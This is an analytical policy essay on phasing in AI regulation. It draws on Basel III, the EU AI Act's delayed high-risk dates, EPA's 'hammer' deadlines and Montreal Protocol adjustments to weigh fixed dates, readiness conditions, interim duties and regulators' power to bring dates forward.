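Basel III, the 2010 accord on bank capital, introduced several requirements at different speeds. The first is a minimum level of common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before anything else does. The minimum is set as a percentage of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. On top of it, banks must hold a *conservation buffer*, which they may run down in bad times if they accept limits on dividends and bonuses.

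The *liquidity ratio* compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it might need during a month of stress. The *leverage ratio* compares its capital with its total exposure, without adjusting for risk, so a bank can't improve the ratio by classifying its assets as safe.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which houses the Basel Committee's secretariat, published the sources for the steps below. The capital and leverage steps come from *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010), and the liquidity steps come from *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision endorses revised liquidity standard*.

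| From 1 January | Common equity minimum | Conservation buffer | Liquidity ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2% (old rule) | – | Supervisors observe | Supervisors monitor |
| 2013 | 3.5% | – | | Trial of a 3% minimum |
| 2014 | 4% | – | | |
| 2015 | 4.5% | – | 60% | Banks disclose it publicly |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 0.625% | 70% | |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 1.25% | 80% | Final adjustments |
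| 2018 | 4.5% | 1.875% | 90% | Planned to bind |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 100% | |

The accord put information duties before binding limits only for the two new ratios. Common equity already had a minimum, so supervisors raised it in steps without a trial period. For the leverage ratio, they planned seven years of monitoring, testing and disclosure before it became binding.

The liquidity ratio was originally due in full in 2015. In January 2013 the governors spread it over four more years to support the economic recovery, according to Simpson Thacher's *Bank Liquidity Requirements* (2013). US regulators allowed less time, requiring 80% in 2015 and 100% by 2017, according to the OCC's *Liquidity Coverage Ratio Final Rule*.

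### Whether banks needed so long

Large banks had nearly met the 2019 capital target by the end of 2013. In June 2011, they were €485.6 billion short of the full requirement, which was 7% (the 4.5% minimum plus the buffer) and surcharges for the biggest banks. The gap fell to €115 billion by the end of 2012, according to BIS, and to €15.1 billion a year later, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian financial newspaper. Banks had closed 97% of the gap while the legal minimum was still 3.5%.

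By the end of 2015, three years before the deadline, no large bank fell short of the Basel III capital requirements. The average liquidity ratio was 125%, according to riskcompliance.biz's *All large internationally active banks meet Basel III minimum and CET1 target*, although individual banks may have been below 100%. The average leverage ratio was 5.6%, well above the 3% minimum being tested.

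Banks seem to have responded more to the announcement than to the application dates. Fritsch and Siedlarek (2022), in *How Do Banks Respond to Capital Regulation?*, studied US banks whose measured capital changed under the new definitions. Regional banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets began making up the difference before US regulators proposed their rules in 2012, which took effect from 2015.

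Smaller banks did not adjust in general, before or after the proposal. Both groups did respond to strict treatment of one kind of asset, the rights to collect payments on other lenders' mortgages, but only after the US proposal came out. Fritsch and Siedlarek infer that banks had not expected this treatment. Early notice therefore helps most when companies know what is coming and believe it will apply to them.

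However, the timetable may be only part of the reason. Fritsch and Siedlarek left out banks with more than $50 billion in assets because stress tests, a separate requirement, constrained those banks more than Basel III did.

Supervisors chose a slow phase-in partly to protect lending, since it let banks build capital out of profits instead of cutting loans. Cohen and Scatigna (2016), in *Banks and capital requirements*, studied 101 large banks and found that retained profits did account for most of the rise in their capital ratios. Lending grew on average, even after inflation, but it shrank among European banks.

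The best evidence about a fast timetable comes from 2011, when the European Banking Authority unexpectedly told large banks to hold more capital. According to studies that Fritsch and Siedlarek review, banks below the new requirement cut their lending compared with banks already above it. They met the target partly by using loopholes to inflate their official capital without adding real equity. Europe was in a debt crisis at the time, which probably made these effects worse.

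It is harder to tell whether the slow timetable prolonged the banks' weakness. The fall in European lending could mean the new rules were too demanding, or weak banks took too long to recover. De Nicoló's model and estimates suggest that tighter capital rules cause a short credit crunch but increase lending in the long run. If so, a slower phase-in also delays the benefit. Nobody has observed the same banks under a faster announced timetable, but large banks closed nearly all of the gap in two and a half years, so they probably didn't need until 2019.

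The Basel III precedent supports a trial period for AI duties that regulators don't yet know how to specify, such as audits of dangerous capabilities, but gives much less support for starting every duty with disclosure. A duty that regulators already understand can bind immediately at a modest level and then tighten, as Basel III's minimum for bank equity did. Basic model security could work the same way. Basel III also specified from the start what would follow disclosure, and when.

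### The order in AI law

AI laws have mostly put information first, but they differ in how soon a company can be fined.

| Law or agreement | Duties start | Fines can start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Same day | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same day | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
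| White House Accord | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Never | None |

The fines also differ in size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the EU's 3% comes to $15 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

SB 53 contains three of the four low-burden duties: incident reporting, whistleblower protection and published frameworks. It addresses the fourth, security, through the framework, in which a large developer must describe how it protects its unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum level of protection.

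New York also requires developers to register and to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California normally allows 15 days. The law took this form after a year of bargaining. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill's duties were broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. They also moved enforcement to January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

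That start date gives companies more time than they need. New York now uses California's revenue threshold of $500 million for large developers, so many of the companies it covers have had similar duties in California since January 2026. The extra time is easier to justify for the regulator, because the state created a new office with the power to write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes. The attorney general also announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Even so, an existing agency could have started receiving incident reports sooner.

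Early reports are also less useful if only one office sees them. New York exempts its incident reports from public records law, which may make companies more candid but keeps researchers and other states from learning from the reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

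Federal law could still override this first stage. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can override one. A draft bill from June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would probably block both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In mid-November New York was still preparing to enforce its law on schedule.

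### Duties without fines

The EU's one-year gap between duties and fines for general-purpose models gives the regulator time to hire staff and lets a company that makes an honest mistake with an unfamiliar rule correct it without a penalty. The trial period for Basel III's leverage ratio served a similar purpose.

A year without fines suits information duties badly, though, because their value depends on complete and honest answers. A company with something to hide has the most reason to say little, and during that year it can do so without risking a fine. Legislators could instead apply fines for lying or failing to report from the first day, and introduce fines for incomplete or badly prepared reports later. This would still protect companies that are trying to comply.

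The voluntary White House Accord sets an earlier deadline for hiring auditors than for setting standards. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September 2026 without any deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that these followed on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

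Hiring an auditor a month before the standards exist does little harm, and may help if the auditor criticises the drafts. The lack of a deadline for the auditors to finish is a bigger weakness. The standards are also internal, so a company could pass an audit against an undemanding rule. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who checks the auditors, though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from an accreditation system.

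Legislators may still learn from the Accord how much lead time audits need. California's earlier bill allowed more than four years before the first compulsory audit, while the Accord gives companies about three months to hire an auditor. If those auditors produce useful findings during 2027, a legislature will have much less reason to wait until 2030. If they can't find enough qualified people or agree on what to test, the longer lead time will look more reasonable.

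### Whether reporting replaces stronger duties

Critics of putting information duties first worry that the later duties will never arrive. Passing a law uses up political effort, and companies can then cite their published frameworks as proof that the problem is under control. There is some evidence for this. California dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 before passing it. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that bills in New York and Illinois included yearly outside audits, but New York's final law centres on disclosure and incident reports. Federal pre-emption would make the problem worse by preventing states from adding to their existing laws.

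Defenders of starting with transparency can reply that the realistic alternative was often no law. Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The American Enterprise Institute also argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. After two years of incident reports, a regulator can make a stronger case for audits or find that they aren't worth the cost.

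This reply is convincing about where to start, but it doesn't show that further duties will follow. A legislature that needs a new bill to add an audit duty will face the same opposition as before. Basel III avoided some of this by scheduling the binding leverage ratio in the same package as the disclosure. An AI law can likewise include the audit duty and its start date from the beginning, even if the regulator fills in the details later. Legislators can still postpone that date, as the EU did with its high-risk duties, but they would have to pass an amendment, whereas if the first law contains only reporting, they can avoid audits by doing nothing.

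## What to do when standards and regulators are not ready

The EU amended its timetable in 2026 because the standards and national authorities that its high-risk duties relied on were late. Any law that sets a start date before its technical details exist can run into this problem. Legislators can delay the duty until the details are ready, or they can write a strict rule that applies in the meantime, as the US Congress did for hazardous waste and air pollution.

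### How the EU's high-risk dates moved

In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The standards matter because a company that follows one can presume that it complies with the law.

The Commission responded on 19 November 2025 by proposing that the duties start only after it had confirmed that support for compliance was ready, or on fixed later dates. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), it would have to confirm that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, according to the draft wording in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025). The duties would bind six months after confirmation for sensitive uses such as hiring, and 12 months after for AI in regulated products such as medical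 devices. Without confirmation, they would bind on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* points out that a finished standard would not have been enough, because only the Commission's decision could start the six- and 12-month periods.

The condition would have made less difference than it seems, because it could have started the duties for hiring software at most about ten months before the long-stop date. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and if the Commission had confirmed readiness that day, those duties would have started in late January 2027. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have affected them, because the long-stop date would have come first.

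Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the condition and turned the two long-stop dates into fixed start dates. The Council took this position on 13 March 2026, and the two parliamentary committees in charge followed five days later by 101 votes to 9. The talks nearly collapsed over the separate question of whether to exempt AI in industrial products, according to Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May, and Parliament adopted the text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

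The law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days before the old deadline of 2 August. If the talks had lasted a few more weeks, the duties would have started without standards, and companies that had stopped preparing would have been in breach. William Fry had advised companies in December 2025 to keep working on compliance because the change was not certain to pass.

| Duties | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final start |
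|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2026 |
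| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | No change | 2 February 2025 |

The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the start date for general-purpose models, whose duties matter most for frontier safety. The transparency rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, started on 2 August 2026 as planned for new systems. Caroli adds that the core high-risk requirements are substantively the same, except that machinery moved to its own safety law. The EU therefore postponed its rules for hiring software and medical devices but did not change its frontier safety duties.

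### What the delay saved

The European Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. That is €4 million to €13 million a month if the estimate is the total for a 16-month delay, or €6 million to €17 million a month if it is a yearly figure.

High-risk AI systems are already in use, so the forecasts that complicate most start dates hardly matter here. The delay was worthwhile if the duties would have prevented less harm each month than they cost, but nobody published a figure for that harm. Even €17 million a month is about four cents for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents, so the duties would not have had to prevent much unfair hiring or faulty medical advice to justify their cost. But the estimate leaves out products that companies might have held back, and the duties might have prevented little harm without standards.

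The European Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, its usual study of a proposal's costs, benefits and alternatives. In the proposal, it called the changes technical and wrote that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". This is hard to accept, since Parliament and the Council later chose a different option. Another option was to postpone only the duties that could not work without standards. The Commission had a staff paper on cost savings and hundreds of consultation responses. These are useful evidence of what companies expected to pay, but they contain much less information about the people the duties were meant to protect.

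### Fixed dates or conditional dates

The case for a conditional date is that companies can't use a standard that does not exist. In *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow*, the Commission promised that companies would have to apply the high-risk rules only once the necessary standards and support tools were in place. This helps small companies most, because large ones can pay lawyers and engineers to interpret a vague requirement. SME United, which represents small businesses, supported tying the date to the standards for this reason. If the standards arrive quickly, a conditional date can also start a duty earlier than a cautious fixed date would.

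A fixed date lets companies book an assessor, schedule a product launch and tell customers when a compliant version will be ready. With a conditional date, they would get only six or 12 months' notice. In the dispute over which to use, consumer groups preferred fixed dates, and so did CCIA Europe, a business group whose members include Google and Meta.

In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, issued in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepted that some reasons for delay were at least partly objective and not fully under the Commission's control. But they worried about people's rights while AI was changing quickly, and asked whether a "moveable deadline" would undermine legal certainty. They also noted that a later start would let more systems qualify for the exemption for those already on the market.

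Their most useful suggestion was to consider keeping the original date for some duties on high-risk AI, such as transparency. A company can tell a customer what its software is for and when it tends to fail without a European standard, but it needs one, or something similar, to know how much testing will satisfy an assessor. Legislators instead postponed the three main sections on high-risk AI together, except for one provision on guidelines.

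The fixed dates also leave the original problem unsolved. In the amendment's preamble, the European Union told the Commission to have support measures in place "in due time", but set no date for most of them and no consequence for being late. Some of the promised guidance is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties start. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo mainly objects that the duties are excessive, but the point also holds for someone who supports them. If the standards are late again, companies can ask for another delay using the argument that worked in 2026.

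### When a late standard benefits someone

A readiness condition gives companies a reason to want the standard delayed. If complying costs a company €2 million a month, then under a pure readiness condition it saves €2 million for each month the standard is late. If the company's engineers also sit on the committee that writes the standard, they can delay it by raising objections, asking for another round of comments or insisting on perfecting a minor clause. Each step may be reasonable on its own, so an outsider would struggle to tell stalling from careful work.

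The regulator may have mixed motives too. Under the EU proposal, the Commission would have judged whether support measures were adequate, including guidance it was supposed to write itself. If it was behind with that work, or under pressure to help European industry, it could have postponed the duties by waiting. If the standards bodies stalled, the Commission could have relied on other tools instead. The long-stop dates also limited how much anyone could gain from delay.

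None of this proves that companies deliberately slowed the AI Act's standards. The work was new, the committees needed agreement from many countries, and the timetable was short, which could also explain the delay. It is still safer to write a rule under which the people who can delay the standard don't benefit from doing so, because the drafter then doesn't need to know their motives.

A statutory default reverses the incentive to delay. Suppose the law imposes a strict rule that costs the company €6 million a month until the standard exists, and complying with the standard would cost €2 million a month. Each month of delay then costs the company an extra €4 million.

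### The US ban on burying hazardous waste

In 1976 the US Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write its main hazardous waste rules. EPA took more than three and a half years. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found in 1985 that EPA had met only 14% of the deadlines Congress had set in environmental laws.

By then Congress had passed a harsher law, the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of November 1984, which banned companies from putting untreated hazardous waste in landfills and other land disposal sites. EPA had to set treatment standards for each group of wastes by a given date, and waste that met them could still go into the ground. If EPA set no standard by that date, an automatic restriction took effect.

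| Deadline | Wastes | If EPA set no standard |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 1986 | Solvents and dioxins | Ban |
| 8 July 1987 | Wastes that California already restricted, such as strong acids and liquids containing cyanide | Ban |
| 8 August 1988 | First third of the other listed wastes | Limits on landfill use |
| 8 June 1989 | Second third | Limits on landfill use |
| 8 May 1990 | Final third, and any earlier wastes still without a standard | Ban |

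Lawyers called the limits of 1988 and 1989 the *soft hammer*. A company could keep using a landfill or waste pond only if the site had protections such as double liners and the company certified that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative. On 8 May 1990 the *hard hammer* replaced the soft hammer, banning all land disposal of any listed waste that still had no standard.

Congress also let EPA postpone a ban by up to two years if the country lacked enough treatment plants, and give an individual company a one-year extension, renewable once. A disposal site could also be exempted if evidence showed that hazardous substances would not migrate out of it.

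EPA had previously met one deadline in seven, but it issued a rule for all five groups by their deadlines. Industry had reason to want the standards, because a factory with no legal way to dispose of its waste might have to stop production. Waste treatment companies wanted them too, because treatment standards brought them customers.

EPA's record is slightly less impressive on closer inspection. In August 1988 it set standards for only part of the first group and left the other wastes under the soft hammer. It also postponed many bans because there were too few treatment plants, so some rules issued on time took effect late. Close scrutiny from Congress after a scandal over the agency's waste clean-up programme probably helped as well. Still, the record is much better than under the 1976 law, and the threat of a ban is the most obvious difference between the two laws.

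### Individual permits when air rules are late

Congress used a milder default in 1990 for toxic air pollution. It told EPA to set standards for every major industry on its list in batches, with the last batch due by November 2000. Section 112(j) of the Clean Air Act sets out what happens if a standard is late:

1. EPA gets 18 more months after the scheduled date.
2. If there is still no standard, each large plant in that industry must apply for a permit.
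3. The permitting authority, usually a state, estimates the limit that EPA would have set and writes it into the plant's permit. For existing plants, this must generally match at least the average of the cleanest 12% in the industry.
4. An existing plant has up to three years after receiving the permit to comply.
5. If EPA later issues its standard, the plant may get up to eight years to switch to it.

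The last step protects companies from paying for two sets of equipment in quick succession. The third step gives states a reason to want EPA to finish, because writing a separate limit for every plant is slow and expensive.

This default worked less well. EPA missed many of the original deadlines, but it issued a cluster of standards in May and June 1999, around the time the 18 extra months ran out for the standards due in November 1997. This suggests the agency was working to the default's date and treating the official deadline as flexible. When the extra time for the last batch ran out in May 2002, dozens of industries still had no standard.

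EPA then softened the default by splitting the permit application into two parts. Companies had to send only a short notice in May 2002 and had two more years to submit the technical details. Environmental groups sued, and EPA agreed to a faster schedule. It issued most of the missing standards by 2004, before states had to write many permits. The default may have sped up the last stage of the work, but EPA was still more than three years late.

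The waste ban would have stopped a common business practice on a particular day, while section 112(j) began with paperwork and gave plants years to comply. EPA could grant exceptions to the waste ban only within limits set by Congress, but it rewrote the section 112(j) application procedure that was supposed to apply when it missed its deadline. A default works better if a regulator that misses its deadline can't postpone the default too.

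### What rushed rules cost

A regulator facing a hard deadline may meet it by writing a bad rule. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of EPA's May 1990 waste rule, which had let companies dilute some corrosive and flammable wastes instead of treating them properly. EPA rewrote those parts, and Congress changed the law again in 1996 to exempt many of the diluted wastes. Companies were unsure for about six years what the rule would finally require.

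EPA's 2004 standard for industrial boilers fared worse. A court struck it down in 2007, EPA finished a replacement in 2013, and existing boilers did not have to comply until 2016, more than 15 years after the standard's original deadline. Section 112(j) was unclear on whether the permit requirement applied again after a court struck down a standard. In both cases the judges objected to how EPA had read the law, so more time might not have saved the rules.

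Drug approval offers more direct evidence about the effects of haste. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has target dates for reviewing new drugs. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a target date were several times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, and few drugs were withdrawn in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The study is still a reason not to judge a deadline only by whether the regulator met it.

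A default is also risky if some people prefer it to the standard. Suppose a law bans the release of new frontier models until the regulator publishes a testing standard. Someone who wants to stop AI development would have a reason to delay the standard, just as a company does under a readiness condition. A government could also impose a ban that the legislature never intended by failing to staff the regulator. The default should therefore be worse than a reasonable standard for everyone who can delay the standard, including the regulator.

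The default also has to be believable. If it would shut down a major industry overnight, companies will expect the legislature to repeal it, so they may not prepare for it. The soft hammer's limits on landfills were easier to carry out than a ban, and they still made waiting unpleasant.

### Four ways to write the start date

A drafter who expects standards to be late has four main options.

| Option | If the standard is late | Who may benefit from lateness | Main risk |
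|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The duty starts anyway | Companies, if they can use it to argue for a postponement | Companies spend money on guesswork, or legislators move the date |
| Readiness condition | The duty waits indefinitely | Companies that want to avoid the duty | The duty never starts |
| Readiness condition with a long-stop date | The duty waits until the long-stop date | The same companies, for a limited time | Everyone treats the long-stop date as the real one |
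| Interim duty until the standard exists | A simpler duty applies from the start | Few, if the interim duty is less convenient than the standard | The interim duty is badly designed or becomes permanent |

A fixed date suits duties that don't need a technical standard, such as whistleblower protection or incident reporting. A pure readiness condition is a good choice only in the rare case where complying without the standard would be pointless, as with a duty to label AI-generated images in a format that every phone can read. Even then, the drafter should ask who could keep the format from being finished.

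A readiness condition with a long-stop date suits expensive duties that depend on outside assessors. The start-date rule can help set both dates. In the earlier forecast, the median arrival is 24 months. If each month of starting late is three times as bad as a month of starting early, the duty should start around month 10. If complying without a standard costs twice as much, the best start moves to about month 18. The drafter can therefore let the duty start in month 10 if the standard is ready and set the long-stop date at month 18. If the duty would also prevent a third less harm without a standard, the long-stop date moves to month 24.

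The law should also make the readiness decision hard to avoid. It can list the tools that companies need, give the regulator 60 days to decide whether they are adequate, and deem them adequate if the regulator doesn't respond by then. Someone other than the body writing the standard should make the decision.

An interim duty is usually better for irreversible harms. It works like a statutory default but is mild enough to apply from the first day. For example, until a testing standard exists, the law could require a frontier developer to run the dangerous-capability tests in its own published framework, keep the full results and let the regulator repeat the tests before release. This would cost more than filing a report but much less than a ban. Companies would want a standard because it would tell them how much testing is enough.

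The AI Act already does something similar for general-purpose models. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard is available. The code was also late. It was due by 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties started, but the EU kept the start date. The comparison with high-risk AI is imperfect, because the code was only ten weeks late, far fewer companies had to comply, and fines were still a year away. Even so, the EU started a technically difficult duty without a finished standard.

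The law should also say how an interim duty ends, including how long companies have to switch once the standard appears and whether the interim duty returns if a court strikes the standard down. If part of a duty is already clear, that part can take full effect immediately. For example, a company selling hiring software could be required from the first day to keep logs and name a person who can overrule a rejection, while the detailed rules on data quality would apply only once the standard is ready.

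## Giving regulators the power to bring dates forward

A long-stop date protects the public if a standard is late, but it doesn't help if dangerous capabilities arrive before that date. Suppose a law requires outside audits of frontier models from 2030, and in 2027 a developer finds that its newest model can shut down a power grid by itself. The legislature could amend the law, but the EU took eight months to turn its 2025 proposal to relax a deadline into an amendment, and a proposal to tighten one would probably meet more opposition.

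Legislators can prepare for capabilities arriving early by letting the regulator bring forward the date when a duty takes effect. Some triggers move the date automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold, while others require a decision. The longest record of bringing dates forward by decision comes from the protection of the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

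### Section 606 of the Clean Air Act

In 1990 the US Congress wrote end dates for the production of ozone-depleting chemicals into the Clean Air Act. Class I contained the most damaging ones, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and foam. Class II contained milder chemicals that companies were adopting as interim replacements. Section 606, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, orders EPA to set a faster schedule on any one of three grounds:

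1. Credible current science about the harm leads EPA to conclude that a faster schedule may be necessary to protect health and the environment.
2. Substitutes are available, and EPA concludes that they make a faster schedule practicable.
3. The Montreal Protocol, the international ozone treaty, has changed to a faster schedule.

EPA does not have to prove both that the danger is worse and that companies can cope. The first ground also sets a low bar, because EPA only has to find that a faster schedule "may be necessary". Once EPA has made the finding, it must act. It can't use section 606 to postpone anything.

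The first two grounds correspond to the two sides of the start-date rule. Evidence of danger makes an early arrival more likely, and a good substitute lowers the monthly cost *k*. Under the earlier forecast, with a median of 24 months and each late month three times as bad as an early one, the best start is month 10. If new evidence halves the median to 12 months, the best start moves to month 5. If the forecast stays the same but the cost of compliance halves, the best start also moves to about month 5. A law that required both findings would leave the date at month 10 in either case.

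Anyone can petition EPA to use the power. The petitioner must show that adequate data exist to support the request, and EPA then has 180 days to grant or deny it. If EPA denies the petition, it must publish its reasons, which the petitioner can then challenge in court. If it grants the petition, it has one year to issue the final rule. When EPA lacks the information to decide, it must use whatever legal authority it has to get more, which matters because companies often hold the best data on their own products. Section 606 itself sets no penalty for missing a deadline, so a petitioner would have to sue if EPA were late.

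### How the Montreal Protocol moves its dates

Governments knew the science was incomplete when they agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, so they included a way to change its timetable, called an *adjustment*. Panels of experts assess the science, environmental effects, and available technology and its costs at least every four years. Based on these assessments, member countries can change how much of a listed chemical they may produce or consume, and by when.

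The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires six months' notice of a proposed adjustment. Countries must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. An adopted adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice.

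The original voting rule required a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). This gave large users a strong position. Under the later rule, neither rich nor poor countries can impose a timetable on the other group.

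Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. At their meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, the members adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments bound all members from 22 September 1993, ten months later. The amendment needed 20 ratifications and entered into force only in June 1994. An earlier amendment, from June 1990, took more than two years to enter into force, and only 65 countries had ratified it by July 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

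Governments could accept such a strong power because it covers only the dates for chemicals already on the list. A country that joins agrees in advance to let the others change those dates, but they can't add chemicals to the list without its consent. An AI law could likewise let the regulator move the start date of an audit duty that the legislature has already passed, while leaving new duties to the legislature.

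### How most CFC production ended four years early

Governments tightened the CFC timetable twice after 1987. These dates are for developed countries, since developing countries had longer.

| Decision | CFC timetable |
|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Halve production and consumption by 1999 |
| Treaty adjustment, June 1990 | End by 2000 |
| EPA rule, July 1992 | End by 1 January 2000 |
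| Treaty adjustment, November 1992 | End by the close of 1995 |
| EPA's faster rule, December 1993 | End by 31 December 1995 |

In February 1992, after NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would stop production of major ozone-depleting substances by the end of 1995. The rule setting the faster schedule followed 22 months later. EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances* explains that the agency was responding to scientific findings about the ozone layer and to petitions from environmental and industry groups.

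Industry had commercial reasons for its support. Chemical companies had spent heavily on substitutes, most of which cost more than CFCs. A company that switched alone would have lost customers to rivals still selling CFCs, but if every company had to stop on the same day, those customers would have to buy substitutes. The treaty extended this protection abroad, and the EPA prohibits trade in bulk ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that are not party to it. A US tax on CFCs, which rose each year, had also made them less attractive.

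Even so, stopping early caused problems for people with old equipment. DuPont, the largest producer, had planned to stop making CFCs at the end of 1994, but in December 1993 EPA asked it to continue for another year so that drivers could still recharge their car air conditioners. The treaty also allowed production after 1995 for uses its members agreed were essential, such as asthma inhalers.

It's hard to say how much section 606 contributed. By December 1993 the scientific findings had worsened, substitutes were available and the treaty had already adopted an earlier date, so all three grounds applied. EPA would have had to match the new treaty date even if nobody had petitioned. The case shows that a regulator with this power can bring a major deadline forward by four years, but not that it will do so against united opposition. The process also took longer than the 18 months that section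 606 allows for a petition and rule, even with the president and much of the industry in favour.

### Why methyl bromide went the other way

Farmers used methyl bromide, another ozone-depleting chemical, to kill pests in soil before planting crops such as strawberries. The United States froze production at the 1991 level in 1994 and set 2001 as the end date. In 1995, the treaty's members chose a later end date of 2010, which they moved forward to 2005 two years later.

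US growers argued that they would lose sales to foreign farmers who could use the chemical for longer, including Mexican growers, who had until 2015. In 1998 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to match the treaty, which delayed the US end date by four years, to 2005. Exemptions for "critical uses" then allowed the United States more than a third of its 1991 consumption in 2005, and declining amounts until 2016.

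CFC producers had dropped their opposition for two reasons, and neither applied to methyl bromide. No single substitute worked on every crop and soil, and foreign competitors faced a later deadline. The growers' complaint had some merit, because part of the production lost in California could have moved to Mexico, with little gain for the ozone layer. But the exemptions fell to a small fraction of the original amount within about a decade, so most growers could manage without methyl bromide when they had to. Congress could have kept the 2001 deadline for crops with good alternatives and exempted the rest.

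Section 606 did not protect against this reversal. A legislature that gives a regulator the power to bring dates forward can pass another law to postpone them.

### The early move to quantum-resistant cryptography

Governments are now bringing forward their dates for replacing encryption that quantum computers could break, a danger that AI has made worse. Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so the US standards agency NIST has approved *post-quantum* algorithms that rely on different mathematics. Officials planned the switch around forecasts of when a large quantum computer would arrive.

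The first dates were distant. A 2022 presidential memorandum required national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to be quantum-resistant by 2035, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography*. The National Security Agency (NSA) was aiming for 2031 for these systems, according to a March 2026 presentation by Stern (2026), who leads its work on the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set dates for civilian agencies.

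| Who | What they must do | By when | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers of new national security systems | Buy only systems that can use the new algorithms | From 1 January 2027 | Mandatory |
| Operators of older national security systems | Phase out equipment that can't use them | 2030 | Mandatory |
| Civilian agencies, for their most important systems | Use them to agree on secret keys | 31 December 2030 | Ordered by the president |
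| The same agencies and systems | Use them for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message | 31 December 2031 | Ordered by the president |
| Federal contractors | Meet the new standards | 31 December 2030 | Draft rule due by 19 December 2026 |
| Owners of critical infrastructure, such as power companies | Nothing, though agencies must help them plan | None | Voluntary |

The first two rows come from an October announcement by the NSA (2026), and the rest from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). The order depends on Congress providing the money, and nobody can go to court to enforce it.

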